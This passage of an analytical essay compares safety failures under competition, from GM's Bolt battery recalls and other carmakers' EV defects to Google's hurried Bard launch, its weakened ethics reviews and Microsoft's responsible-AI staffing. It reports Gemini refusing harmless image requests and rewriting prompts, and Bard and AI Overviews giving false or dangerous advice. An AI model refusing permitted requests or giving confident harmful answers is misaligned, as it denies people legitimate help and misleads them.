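GM had begun worrying about Tesla again by then. In 2013 its chief executive, Dan Akerson, was impressed by Tesla's Model S luxury sedan and had about a dozen promising managers study how Tesla might bring GM down. According to Higgins's *Tesla vs. GM*, GM's engineers objected that Tesla's type of battery cell carried a risk of fire and that its large touchscreen would distract drivers. Three Model S cars caught fire that autumn, at least one after debris pierced the battery from below. Tesla raised the cars slightly with a software update and later fitted a thicker protective plate.

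The task force heard that Tesla might sell a $35,000 car with a 200-mile range as early as 2016. GM's teams had reached about 150 miles. Steve Girsky, GM's vice chairman, told them, "If you can't get this to 200 miles don't bring it out." That autumn GM announced that it was working on a 200-mile car, which became the Bolt.

Tesla's unveiling of the Model 3 on 31 March 2016 was a public shock with an exact date, unlike the gossip that reached Lutz in 2005. Fortune (2016) reported that some buyers had camped overnight to reserve a car they had never seen. Tesla had 276,000 reservations by the end of 2 April and more than 325,000 by 7 April, according to *Reservations for Tesla Model 3 Top 325,000, but Questions Remain*.

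The Model 3 unveiling came too late to shape the Bolt, though. GM had publicly committed to the car's range more than two years earlier, and its recall records show that Bolts later recalled for a defect were built from 26 July 2016. In response to the unveiling, GM's head of propulsion stressed that the Bolt would be first to market (Electrek, *GM executive takes swipe at the Model 3 and Tesla*). The clearest schedule change afterwards came in June 2017, when GM was bringing forward nationwide sales as Model 3 deliveries approached, according to Morris (2017), *GM Pushes Up Nationwide Release of Bolt EV*. This put Bolts into more states sooner but did not shorten the car's engineering, because it was already on sale.

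### The Bolt fires

A few years later, parked Bolts began to catch fire. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2020, and in November, after five fires, GM recalled cars from the 2017 to 2019 model years. GM did not know the cause and told owners to limit charging to 90% as a precaution. In late April 2021 it introduced what it called the final remedy, in which dealers would check the battery, replace any suspect modules and install software to monitor the battery for signs of trouble.

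The remedy lasted about two months. General Motors' *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-560* (2021) gives the sequence:

- *2 July 2021.* GM learned from a news report that a repaired Bolt had burned.
- *13 July.* It learned of a fire in a second repaired car.
- *14 July.* It told owners to park outdoors after charging and not to charge overnight.
- *17 July.* Its senior safety committee decided on a new recall.
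- *21 July.* Experts from GM and the battery's maker, LG, identified the cause.
- *23 July.* GM filed the recall, with a promise to replace defective modules.

The cause was two manufacturing faults in the same cell. The metal tab connected to one electrode, the anode, was torn, and the separator, the thin film that keeps the two electrodes apart, was folded. Each fault was rare, but together they could cause a short circuit inside the battery, especially if the owner often ran it low and then charged it fully. GM estimated that 1% of the recalled cars had the defect.

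GM limited the July recall to cells from one LG factory in South Korea because LG's data suggested that only those were faulty. Three days after filing, GM heard of a fire in a Bolt outside that group. LG then took apart more cells and found that both faults could occur elsewhere. In August GM recalled every other Bolt it had built, including 52,417 in the United States, according to General Motors' *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-650* (2023). Together with the first group, which GM had revised to 57,414, that brought the total to 109,831 cars in the United States and about 141,000 worldwide.

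NHTSA's *Electric Vehicle Battery Fires* (2022) counted 24 reported fires and one injury among 2017 to 2020 models. GM had confirmed 14 fires by October 2021. At that time, it expected the recalls to cost $2 billion, and LG agreed to pay $1.9 billion of that, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Fires in electric car batteries are leading to recalls, lawsuits, and fear*.

Two facts point to LG's quality control, rather than a rushed launch, as the cause of the defects. LG was still making potentially defective cells in 2021, whereas a rushed launch in 2016 should have produced faults mainly in early cars. Hyundai, which also bought batteries from LG, had its own fires. The demand for range may have contributed indirectly, although a larger battery does not in itself cause torn tabs or folded separators. Yury Gogotsi, a battery researcher at Drexel University, told the Inquirer that carmakers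 were under tremendous pressure to extend driving distances, and that a battery becomes more dangerous as it stores more energy. Girsky's ultimatum, which he issued with Tesla in mind, was an example of that pressure.

GM had more control over its response. Hyundai had recalled about 82,000 cars and replaced their batteries, whereas GM first tried to detect bad cells with software before it knew what made them bad. InsideEVs wrote at the time that "either Hyundai was too cautious, or GM is overlooking the risks". The July fires showed that Hyundai's caution was justified. The Information called GM's handling "muddled" and complained that GM's spokesman could not say whether the company would check every battery.

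Even so, the reformed GM did far better than the company Valukas had described. It filed a new recall three weeks after learning of the first fire in a repaired car, and made that decision four days before anyone knew the cause. With the ignition switch, its staff had spent years looking for an explanation before they acted. But even after the reforms, GM still depended on other people's analysis. It set the limits of the July recall using data from the company that had made the faulty cells, much as NASA's reviewers had relied on the engineers whose work they were checking.

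GM eventually replaced the batteries in the older cars and installed diagnostic software in most of the newer ones. It had used software before, but this time it knew which fault to look for. In October 2024 it recalled 107 of the repaired cars because the diagnostic software might not have installed properly, according to Justia's *CHEVROLET BOLT EV 2021* (2024).

### Ford, Toyota and Volkswagen

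Other carmakers' electric launches went wrong in different ways. The Autopian's *This Huge List Of EV Defects* collects many of them. The list cannot show how common problems are, but it helps separate faults in new technology from ordinary ones.

In June 2022 Ford recalled 48,924 Mustang Mach-E crossovers because their contactors, the heavy switches that connect the battery to the rest of the car, could overheat under hard driving. Like GM, Ford tried a cheap fix first, in this case a software update. The update proved inadequate, and in October 2023 Ford recalled about 35,000 of the cars again to replace the hardware. Inexperience is a plausible cause, since a petrol car has no such part. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, later admitted that the Mach-E's wiring was 1.6 kilometres longer than necessary, which is the kind of mistake a company makes on its first attempt and not evidence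 that anyone skipped a test.

In February 2023, the battery of an F-150 Lightning, Ford's electric pickup, caught fire in a company storage lot. Ford halted production for about five weeks, despite any pressure its managers felt to match Tesla. It traced the fault to its supplier's cells and recalled 18 trucks. The halt was expensive because Ford had a long waiting list.

In June 2022, within weeks of launching its first mass-market electric car, the bZ4X, Toyota recalled about 2,700 of them because the wheel bolts could loosen and the wheels could come off. It told owners to stop driving the cars and offered to buy some back. Carmakers already had long experience with bolting on wheels. Toyota had also been slower than most rivals to sell a fully electric car, so a rush to follow Tesla is a poor explanation for the defect, although a company that starts late can still hurry the last year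 of a project.

Volkswagen offers the best evidence of haste. In 2020 it let early buyers of its ID.3 hatchback either take the car in September without two digital functions or wait until later in the year for the complete software. The missing functions were conveniences, not safety features. The Autopian found the software in the larger ID.4 slow and glitchy, but noted that the petrol-powered Golf GTI had similar problems. Volkswagen was struggling with software in general, which it was trying to bring in-house partly because Tesla did it so well.

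### Recall rates and quality surveys

The Autopian also reproduces figures that the recall-management company Sedgwick compiled for the news site Axios. From 2017 to mid-2022, electric cars made up 1% of vehicles recalled in the United States but no more than about 0.4% of vehicles on the road, so their recall rate per vehicle was at least two and a half times the average.

The comparison is weaker evidence against the incumbents than it looks. Electric cars were mostly new models, and new models of any kind are recalled more often. The figures also include Tesla, which sold most of America's electric cars in those years, so they don't show how the incumbents did. A fair test would compare each established carmaker's electric models with its petrol models of the same age.

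In J.D. Power's 2022 quality study, owners of electric cars reported 240 problems per 100 vehicles, compared with 173 for petrol and diesel cars. Most such problems are irritations rather than hazards. Consumer Reports ranked electric SUVs as the least reliable type of vehicle, but the faults were often in climate controls, trim and electronics unrelated to the electric drive. The Autopian's editor suggested that the pandemic was also a cause, because engineers had developed many of these cars remotely while suppliers were in turmoil.

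### Hiring, regulation and the diesel scandal

Carmakers also reorganised their engineering staff during these years. In 2018 GM announced that it would cut its salaried workforce by 15% while putting more resources into electric and self-driving cars. In 2020 it set out to hire 3,000 people, many of them software engineers, and in 2024 it laid off more than 1,000 from its software and services division. Ford cut about 3,000 office and contract jobs in 2022 as it moved money into electric cars. These announcements did not include separate figures for safety engineers. A company that cuts and hires on this scale can lose people who remember why a test exists, but no investigation has traced any of these recalls to a departure.

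Regulation, as well as Tesla, gave carmakers a reason to hurry. Staff at GM told Rauch in 2008 that strict fuel-economy standards would eventually justify the Volt. In Europe, carmakers faced fines from 2020 if their new cars' average carbon dioxide emissions exceeded a limit, which gave Volkswagen a reason to deliver the ID.3 that year whether or not its software was ready.

Volkswagen also needed a new image. In September 2015 American regulators revealed that the company had fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only during them. About 11 million cars worldwide had it. In June 2016, nine months after the scandal and less than three months after the Model 3 unveiling, Volkswagen announced a plan for more than 30 electric models by 2025. The timing alone doesn't show how much each event contributed, but Volkswagen had to replace diesel,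 its main low-emission technology in Europe, with or without Tesla. The cheating had begun years earlier, and was another case of an incumbent's norms failing through no fault of an outsider.

### The retreat

The pressure to sell electric cars eased in 2025, at least in the United States. The federal tax credit of up to $7,500 for buyers ended on 30 September. GM announced charges of $1.6 billion in October and another $6 billion in January 2026 as it cut back its electric plans. In December 2025 Ford announced charges of $19.5 billion and ended production of its all-electric Lightning truck. It said the truck's successor would carry a petrol generator to recharge the battery, the arrangement GM had chosen for the Volt in 2006.

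GM stopped making the Volt in 2019 and the original Bolt in 2023. It revived the Bolt for the 2027 model year with lithium iron phosphate cells, which store less energy for their weight than the original battery's cells but are harder to set alight. They are also cheaper, so GM had a financial reason to choose them as well as a safety one.

If competition with Tesla made electric cars less safe, slower programmes should produce fewer defects. It is too early to check this in the recall record, because recalls can come years after a car goes on sale. The first Bolt recall came after about four years.

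### Xiaomi and the Chinese regulators

Competition was speeding up in China. Xiaomi, a phone and household electronics maker, announced in March 2021 that it would build electric cars, and it launched its first, the SU7 sedan, three years later. Xiaomi received nearly 89,000 orders for the car in 24 hours. Farley had one shipped to the United States, drove it for six months and said he did not want to give it up. Xiaomi challenged China's carmakers, and some foreign ones, from outside the industry, as Tesla had challenged GM.

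The established Chinese companies were also competing over driver assistance. In February 2025 BYD, the country's largest electric carmaker, said it would fit such a system to almost all its models at no extra charge. On 29 March, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province and caught fire, killing three university students. By Xiaomi's account, the car had been steering itself at 116 kilometres an hour towards roadworks that closed the lane. It detected an obstacle and warned the driver, who took over about a second later. The car hit the barrier within seconds of the warning, at about 97 kilometres an hour.

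The industry ministry called nearly 60 industry representatives to a meeting on 16 April, 18 days after the crash. It told carmakers to stop advertising driver assistance as "autonomous driving", to stop trying out unfinished features on customers, and to get approval before sending significant driver-assistance updates to cars already on the road. Tesla had released Autopilot as this kind of update, and after the death at Williston the NTSB could only recommend changes.

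In September 2025 Xiaomi recalled 116,887 SU7s to correct their highway driver assistance with a remote software update. The next month another SU7 crashed and burned in Chengdu, and bystanders could not open its doors to reach the driver, who died. In early 2026 the ministry published a rule requiring mechanical door releases from 2027, which will ban the purely electronic handles that Tesla had helped make fashionable.

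The ministry's restrictions made caution less of a competitive disadvantage. A carmaker that holds back an unfinished feature on its own may lose buyers to a bolder rival, but not if every company has to wait for approval. But approval protects drivers only if officials test the software properly, and carmakers that want to launch quickly have a strong incentive to rush them.

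## Google after ChatGPT, 2022–2024

Google needed nobody's permission to release a chatbot, whereas Chinese carmakers now need official approval for significant driver-assistance updates. Only Google's own managers and reviewers could hold a chatbot back, and they had much less time than GM had spent on Super Cruise. Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public on 21 March 2023, 111 days after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

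### Reviews before ChatGPT

Google announced its AI Principles in 2018, after employees protested its work on a Pentagon drone project. The seven principles include avoiding unfair bias and testing for safety. Jen Gennai helped write them and set up the Responsible Innovation team that applied them to products, according to Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*. Wired reported that the team had about a dozen people and would test a product for months. Google completed more than 100 reviews in the first six months. VentureBeat noted that some of them led Google to change research or hold back a commercial product.

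Google's *The AI Principles Review Process* sets out four steps:

1. A team asks for advice, or reviewers pick up a new research paper or product idea themselves.
2. Reviewers weigh the likely benefits and harms, consult specialists in privacy, security and fairness, and apply precedents from earlier cases.
3. They decide whether Google should pursue the project. If it might affect several products, a council of senior executives decides.
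4. They recommend tests and changes.

The third step formally gave reviewers the power to stop a project, but Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) describes a milder process in which they gave "launch guidance". This could mean approval, approval with recommendations or a more thorough rework, and most projects could launch if the team followed the suggestions.

Google's reviews held back its chatbots. In 2020 a team wanted to release Meena, LaMDA's predecessor, at least in a limited form. Google's leaders refused because Meena didn't meet the company's principles on safety and fairness, according to Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on it. His account is in *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Fox Business. LaMDA went through eleven reviews, and by late 2022 Google was offering it only to a small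 number of outsiders, through an experimental app.

Google might have released LaMDA earlier anyway. It considered launching a version at its conference in May 2022, according to Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had come to believe the chatbot was sentient. He said the company dropped the idea when his claims began causing controversy internally. If he was right, both the review process and the controversy delayed LaMDA.

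Most product teams at Google did not have to get an ethics review. Lemoine told Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022) that teams such as Search, Ads and YouTube were "in no way, shape, or form" required to get one from his division. If his colleagues could not persuade a team that ethics would improve its product, the team went ahead without them. Lemoine is not an ideal source, because Google later fired him for publishing his conversations with LaMDA, but other employees confirmed his account in Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). They said that ethics reviews were almost entirely voluntary, except for research papers, Google Cloud's products and sensitive subjects such as biometrics and children. Google was therefore strict with a few conspicuous models but let the teams behind most other products decide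 whether to have them reviewed.

### Gebru and Mitchell

Google's ethics researchers had lost much of their standing two years before ChatGPT. In 2020 the company blocked Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its ethical AI team, from publishing a paper on the risks of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Gebru and Mitchell warned that these models could produce abusive or discriminatory language.

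Gebru left in December 2020 and Mitchell the following February. Gebru said Google fired her for refusing to retract the paper and then complaining about it in an email to colleagues. Google said that it hadn't fired her and that her research wasn't rigorous enough. It accused Mitchell of breaking its code of conduct by saving work emails to a personal account. More than a dozen current and former employees told Bloomberg that the departures were a turning point. Nyalleng Moorosi, a former Google researcher, recalled "a scary time", because the company had hired people like her to say when a product wasn't ready.

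In May 2021 Google promised to double its AI ethics research staff to 200. A year later it would not tell Tech Brew how many people the staff had, and Alex Hanna, who had left the team in February 2022, said the doubling "definitely hasn't happened". In January 2022 Google refused to let El Mahdi El Mhamdi, a part-time researcher, publish a paper arguing that the largest models were less secure and posed greater privacy risks.

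This history weakens any simple comparison of Google before and after ChatGPT. By 2023 ethics staff were saying that objecting was futile, but some had learned this from what happened to Gebru and Mitchell. Google's reporting culture, as Reason uses the term, had suffered before ChatGPT was released.

### The hundred-day deadline

At a staff meeting in early December 2022, an employee asked whether Google had missed an opportunity by not releasing LaMDA. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, replied that the company had to move "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the risk to its reputation, according to Entrepreneur, citing CNBC. Pichai told the meeting that Google needed to be "bold and responsible", according to Newsio (2022).

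Google's executives were already reconsidering that caution. Less than two weeks after ChatGPT's release, the Advanced Technology Review Council met, a panel of senior executives that included Dean and the company's top lawyer, Kent Walker. The New York Times' *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution* describes a meeting at which Walker told the council that Pichai was pushing hard to release Google's AI and that it should fast-track projects. Gennai, who was there, summarised his message in a recording that the Times reviewed as "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." By her account, some executives said they would maintain safety standards.

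The words are Gennai's paraphrase, and Walker did invite concerns. But the people responsible for judging whether products were ready had heard from the chief executive's representative that releasing them was the company's priority. That is better evidence of pressure on a safety process than the phrase "code red", which could have meant only that engineers should work harder.

Wired reported that Google gave Sissie Hsiao, the executive in charge of Bard, 100 days to build the new chatbot. That left little time for a review lasting months, and Google shortened Bard's review.

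In December, Gennai also told the responsible innovation group that some compromises might be necessary to speed up releases. Google scored new products in several categories to judge whether they were ready for release. Gennai said child safety would stay at 100%, but for fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, "we might be at 80, 85 percent, or something". Because these were readiness scores, 85% doesn't mean that 15% of the answers would be biased.

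It makes sense to be stricter about child safety than about fairness, but bias had not become less harmful since November. Gennai's stated reason for accepting more of it was the pace of releases. Her remark is more direct evidence than the timing alone that the lower standard was linked to competition.

In January 2023 The New York Times reported on a slide presentation in which Google planned more than 20 new products for the year and a version of its search engine with chatbot features. Google had set up a fast review called the "Green Lane" to push the staff who check for fairness and ethics to approve AI products more quickly. It also planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take and to find ways for development teams to review their own work.

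Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase". He was hardly neutral, since his company's release had set off the rush, but the rest of the presentation supports his reading. Google prioritized accuracy, safety and removing misinformation for the search demonstration. It set a lower bar for other products, where it would try to curb hateful, dangerous and false output but not necessarily prevent it. It listed copyright, privacy and antitrust as the main risks, all of which could bring lawsuits or fines against Google.

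### The telescope error

Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft presented a chatbot for its Bing search engine. In Google's promotional material, Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, although another telescope had taken one in 2004. Reuters pointed out the mistake on 8 February, and Alphabet's market value fell by about $100 billion that day.

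The error harmed shareholders, at least on paper, but a wrong fact about a telescope was unlikely to hurt anyone else. The fall in the share price is a poor measure of how serious the mistake was, because investors were also watching Microsoft's launch and may have worried more about Google's place in search than about Bard's mistake. The error suggests haste, because Google chose the example itself and could have found the mistake with a quick search.

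Elizabeth Reid, a vice president of search at Google, later testified in the government's antitrust case that the company had not rushed Bard out to beat Microsoft. Search Engine Land's *Alternative facts?* called this impossible to believe. Even if she was right, Google could have been rushing to catch ChatGPT, and a 100-day deadline is hard to reconcile with an unhurried launch.

### The decision to release Bard

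Google asked about 80,000 employees to test Bard. One called it "a pathological liar". Another found its instructions for landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and a third said its scuba-diving advice could cause serious injury or death. In February an employee wrote on an internal message group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the note, and many agreed that the answers were contradictory or plainly wrong.

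The testing probably improved Bard, since 80,000 testers will find more bad answers than a dozen. But it could not replace a review, because the testers had other jobs, most were not safety specialists, and none could postpone the launch.

In March, two reviewers on Gennai's team submitted their risk evaluation. Two people familiar with the process told The New York Times that the reviewers thought Bard wasn't ready despite its safeguards and recommended blocking its release. The same people said Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Bloomberg reported she had overruled the evaluation.

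Gennai gave a different account. She told the Times that she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions" and added more risks to the document. She told Bloomberg that she then escalated the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited experimental launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Because Bard was an experiment, she said, the reviewers weren't supposed to give an opinion on whether to proceed.

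The two accounts agree that Gennai changed the reviewers' document before senior leaders decided on the launch. Her explanation that reviewers shouldn't have made a recommendation is also a reason to remove it. If she removed it, the leaders could have read a longer list of risks without learning that the reviewers wanted to stop the launch. That would be a small example of what Vaughan called structural secrecy.

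According to Wired, Google denied that any team with a blocking role had advised against the launch. That could be literally true even if the Times's sources were right, provided the two reviewers had no such role. Gennai said they didn't, because Bard was an experiment. Yet Google described an ordinary process in which reviewers decided whether to pursue a project, and a council of executives took over if it affected several products. Google could escalate Bard under that process, but treating the reviewers' opinion as out of place was inconsistent with it.

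Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders expected the public to forgive Bard's shortcomings if it was called an experiment, much as Tesla had called Autopilot a beta. The label also limited what the reviewers could do. It was partly accurate, though, because Google at first opened Bard only to some users, and said it did so because of the internal debates. Neither newspaper reported that anyone had followed Bard's advice on flying or diving.

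### Staff who welcomed the new pace

Some Google employees thought the company had been too cautious. The best known were Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, who had built the chatbot that became LaMDA. For more than a year they pressed Google to share it with outside researchers, add it to the Google Assistant and offer a public demonstration. Pichai asked them to stay but would not promise a public release, and in late 2021 they left to start Character, whose chatbots played well-known figures.

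Their frustration is understandable, but Character's history also supports the caution of Google's reviewers. Gennai's team had warned that chatbots could hurt users who became emotionally attached to them. Character later faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. The lawsuits don't prove that the chatbots caused the deaths, but the risk Google's reviewers identified was serious.

Other complaints concerned bureaucracy more than safety. A former employee told Bloomberg that before the code red, engineers struggled to get access to Google's most advanced models and often tested ideas on other companies' models first. This restricted access didn't help safety reviewers, and it gave Google's engineers less chance to learn how its models failed. Nemade, who had seen the company's leaders turn down Meena, said some "positive changes" were coming out of the code red. Some people at Google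 also believed the company had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

Later in 2023 The Information described what managers called "Bard speed". Legal reviews of new features could start and finish in a day, and a feature that might once have taken a quarter to prepare took a week. The change startled some staff and invigorated others. Reviews may have become faster simply because documents no longer waited for weeks in a queue. The faster pace is worrying only if reviewers also had less time to read each document.

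Google had been cautious partly to protect its business. The Journal found that years of controversy had left executives worried that a public demonstration could hurt the company's reputation and its search advertising. Staff who wanted to go faster were therefore right that some of the delay had nothing to do with protecting users, but the two reviewers who opposed Bard in March objected to its inaccurate and dangerous answers.

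### Staffing and reviews in 2023

On 20 January 2023 Alphabet announced that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, roughly 6% of its workforce. The responsible AI team lost at least three people, including its head of governance and programmes. If the team had between 100 people (its approximate size in 2021) and the promised 200, three would be 1.5% to 3% of it, a smaller share than across the company. Losing someone so senior matters more than the number of people lost. Alphabet had also hired heavily during the pandemic and was cutting costs throughout the company, so ChatGPT may not have caused these losses.

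Norms around safety and ethics work at Google seem to have changed more than staff numbers. Several employees told Bloomberg that managers had instructed safety and ethics staff not to get in the way of generative AI products or try to kill them. Google had restricted the mailing lists and internal channels where staff once voiced doubts, officially to reduce toxicity. It had also separated the teams working on AI features, which made it hard for other staff to see what the company was building. Bloomberg's account came from 18 current and former workers, who may not have been typical. A Google spokesman said the company was still investing in the teams that applied its principles.

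Google's published record for that year looks better. In its *AI Principles Progress Update 2023*, Google reported that it had more than doubled its reviews, to over 500, and was now reviewing every generative AI project. Reviews had been mostly voluntary, so covering every such project improved the formal process.

The total doesn't show how thorough the reviews were. Google did not publish the number of reviewers or the time they spent. If the number of reviewers stayed the same, each project got less than half as much attention as before. Google also did not say how many launches the reviews had delayed.

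Google was also moving the reviews into its general system for managing business risk. In Fox Business' *Former Google employee*, an anonymous former employee said that the risk assessment had shifted from how a model might affect users to how it might hurt the business. The employee also said that managers assigned reviews through an online form with no alerts, often to people without a technical background, and that product teams could refuse reviewers' requests for tests. Google replied that these were old claims from a single former employee and an inaccurate account of how it launched products.

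One anonymous source is weak evidence, but Google's own reports confirm part of the story. They also show that Google had already moved the Responsible Innovation team into its compliance office by the end of 2022. Google described the move as a sign of maturity and may well have planned it before ChatGPT appeared.

### Gemini's images

Google's rules on generating pictures of people are the clearest example of one safeguard changing over time. In 2022 reviewers were worried about pornography, stereotypes and fake images of real people, so Google blocked its image models from generating any people, even in internal tests. Employees were disappointed, especially because other companies' models could generate people. Researchers then generated 20,000 artificial faces and showed that existing software could pick out the photorealistic ones. Google therefore allowed people in the images as long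 as no face looked real.

At that point Google still kept Imagen, one of these models, from the public. Google's tests had found a bias towards lighter skin and towards Western stereotypes about which sex does which job. In 2023 reviewers again weighed the risk of fakes, against the benefit to small businesses and creators who wanted high-quality pictures. They agreed to allow photorealistic images of people, subject to strict testing and safety filters. The first relaxation had followed a specific experiment, but Google's report explains the second by weighing benefits against risks. Release had become easier to justify once competitors were offering the same thing.

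In February 2024 users found that Gemini, formerly Bard, seemed to refuse to draw white men and produced racially diverse Nazis. According to Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures*, Google's software had been rewriting users' requests to make the pictures more diverse. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, said Google had tuned the model without accounting for cases "that should clearly not show a range", and that the model had become far too cautious and refused harmless requests. He promised extensive testing before the feature returned.

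The pictures offended and misinformed people and set off a political row, but nobody reported a physical injury. They were also evidence against the former employee's claim that Google's leaders no longer cared about fairness, because a company indifferent to bias would not have rewritten its users' requests to counteract it. Platformer saw the failure as a sign that companies should loosen their chatbots' guardrails.

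Haste is still a plausible cause, because a tester who asked for a few historical figures would have found the fault. But slower companies might have struggled too. Albergotti (2024), in *Google’s AI problems expose deeper industry dilemma*, tried OpenAI's image generator, which had its own instructions on diversity. When he asked for a group of surgeons, it drew five white men, and it refused to draw a beautiful white model. Nobody had a reliable way to control such details, and brief testing would have made Google less likely to find the worst mistakes.

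Bloomberg's *Google Trims Jobs in Trust and Safety* (2024) reported that Google was cutting fewer than ten people that month from a trust and safety group of about 250, while asking members of the group to stand by over the weekend to test Gemini. Google said it had planned the cuts long before, and they did not affect the members who worked directly on Gemini. Another source described the wider team's workload as overwhelming. Wired reported that Google later added 15 trust and safety roles, so it probably ended up with slightly more trust and safety staff than before. It added them after the failure, when the weekend volunteers were already running tests that would have been more useful before the launch.

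In April 2024 Pichai moved the responsible AI teams into Google DeepMind, the division that builds Gemini, to help the company develop products faster, according to Bloomberg (2024). The move brought the researchers closer to the models, which may have made it easier for them to influence the models early. It also placed the researchers under the managers responsible for finishing those models, the arrangement that weakened NASA's safety offices. Google began publishing system cards for its chatbot in late 2023, but its 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro was late.

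### AI Overviews

In May 2024 Google began placing AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above its search results. Within days users were sharing screenshots of answers that recommended using glue to keep cheese on pizza and eating a small rock a day as part of a healthy diet. McKay reported in *Google Acknowledges Flaws in AI Search Overviews, Promises Improvements* that Reid, by then head of search, had explained the errors and described the company's fixes.

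Most people would recognise the advice about glue and rocks as nonsense, and the episode produced far more ridicule than known injuries. But unlike Bard, which had been a separate product with a warning label, AI Overviews appeared in the search engine people already used to look up symptoms and medicines, and some of its errors would have been much harder to spot.

Reid told staff in June that it was important not to "hold back features just because there might be occasional problems", according to audio obtained by CNBC. She said Google should take risks thoughtfully, act with urgency and fix problems as it found them. Search Engine Land's *Head of Google Search* reports that she also promised extensive testing. No search engine could launch anything that had to be perfect first, and Google can correct an answer far more quickly than a carmaker can replace a battery.

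Google had applied a stricter rule to Meena in 2020. Under Reid's rule, users find some of the faults that reviewers used to look for. That works well enough for a pizza recipe, because the user can see that something is wrong and send the company a screenshot. But someone who gets a plausible wrong answer about a medicine may never report it.

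## Safety staff at Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, 2022–2026

Google reported more than 500 AI reviews in 2023 but not how many people carried them out. Microsoft's *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023) said that nearly 350 of its employees worked on responsible AI, its term for keeping AI systems in line with its principles, in May 2023. Of these, 129 did so full time, and the rest did it as a core part of another job. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) said the group grew by 16.6% in the second half of 2023, to over 400, and that more than half now worked on it full time.

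Growth of 16.6% from 350 gives 408 people, and more than half of 408 is at least 205. The amount of work they did depends on how much of their week the part-timers gave to it. Two guesses show the range:

| | May 2023 | End of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 350 | 408 |
| Full time | 129 | 205 |
| Full-time equivalents, if the others give a fifth of their time | 173 | 246 |
| Full-time equivalents, if the others give half their time | 240 | 307 |

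Working time grew by 42% on the first guess and 28% on the second, so the headcount probably understates the increase. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024) reports that the new members included existing employees as well as new hires.

The share of Microsoft's AI staff who work on responsible AI is harder to estimate. *Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024), from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, compared a guess of 300 full-time equivalents with the 7,133 AI employees that the data firm glass.ai had counted at the company in March 2023. It concluded that at most 4% of Microsoft's AI workforce worked on responsibility. If Microsoft hired AI engineers quickly enough during 2023, that share fell even as the responsible-AI group grew.

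The same figures can be used to check the often-repeated claim that 30 people build AI for every one working on its safety, which Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology popularized in their 2023 talk *The AI Dilemma*. At Microsoft that spring, the ratio was about 19 to one counting everyone with responsible-AI duties, and about 54 to one counting only those who worked on it full-time. Thirty to one falls within that range, but the range is too wide to confirm it. Responsible AI also covers fairness, privacy and much else, so counting only people who work on catastrophic risks would give a far more lopsided ratio. The 30-to-one figure is reasonable as a rough impression of an imbalance, but it is too imprecise for judging whether a particular company is getting better or worse.

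None of these numbers measure seniority or authority. A company could hire 58 people to write guidance, lose the one executive who could postpone a launch, and report a gain of 57. Microsoft had just closed a team of seven, which a count of 350 would not show.

### The ethics and society team

Microsoft's ethics and society team helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. One former employee said designers would look at the principles and say, "I don't know how this applies." The team invented a role-playing game, Judgment Call, to help them imagine what could go wrong with a product. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* gives its size over time:

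- *2020.* About 30 people, including engineers, designers and philosophers.
- *October 2022.* About seven, after a reorganisation moved most of the others elsewhere in Microsoft.
- *6 March 2023.* None. The company told the remaining staff on a video call that it was eliminating the team.

John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, explained the October reorganisation to the team afterwards in a meeting, and Platformer obtained the audio. He said the pressure from Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, was "very very high" to take OpenAI's newest models and "move them into customers hands at a very high speed". When an employee asked him to reconsider, he replied that he didn't think he would, because "the pressures remain the same".

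Three-quarters of the team had gone before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so the losses were not a reaction to its release. The clearest statement of the reasons for them also came before that date. According to Microsoft's *Meeting the AI moment* (2023), a small group of the company's leaders and responsible-AI experts began privately using something similar to ChatGPT early in the summer of 2022. They concluded that advances they had expected around 2033 would arrive in 2023. The technology surprised Microsoft, but the company had months to plan the publicity. Google was in nearly the opposite position, because it already had the technology and was surprised by the publicity.

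Microsoft also had more to gain than to lose in search. It told investors that each percentage point of the market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year. An established firm with a small share of a market can hurry for the same reasons as an outsider, so the pressure Montgomery described seems to have come more from a wish to gain market share than to protect it.

Microsoft closed the team in March, after ChatGPT's release, despite Montgomery's assurance in October that it was not going away. But the closure completed a process Microsoft had started earlier, and it came during company-wide layoffs of 10,000 people. Other firms were also cutting related staff. Bloomberg Law described layoffs that "gutted trust and safety teams" at companies including Meta and Google. Many of those teams mainly police what users post, which is a different job from testing an AI model.

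Some of those cuts also came before ChatGPT. At the start of November 2022, Twitter's new owner, Elon Musk, dismissed about half its employees. Yoel Roth, then Twitter's head of trust and safety, said his organisation had lost about 15% of its staff. By those figures, trust and safety's share of Twitter's workforce rose by about 70%, even though the team shrank.

Microsoft said it broke the team up because a single team could not meet its objectives, and that it had spread specialists through the product groups, as it had for privacy and security. A specialist who sits with the designers may well hear about a bad idea sooner, but also works for the people who have to ship the product. Members of the team told Platformer that as Microsoft concentrated on beating its rivals to market, its leaders had lost interest in the long-term thinking the team was good at.

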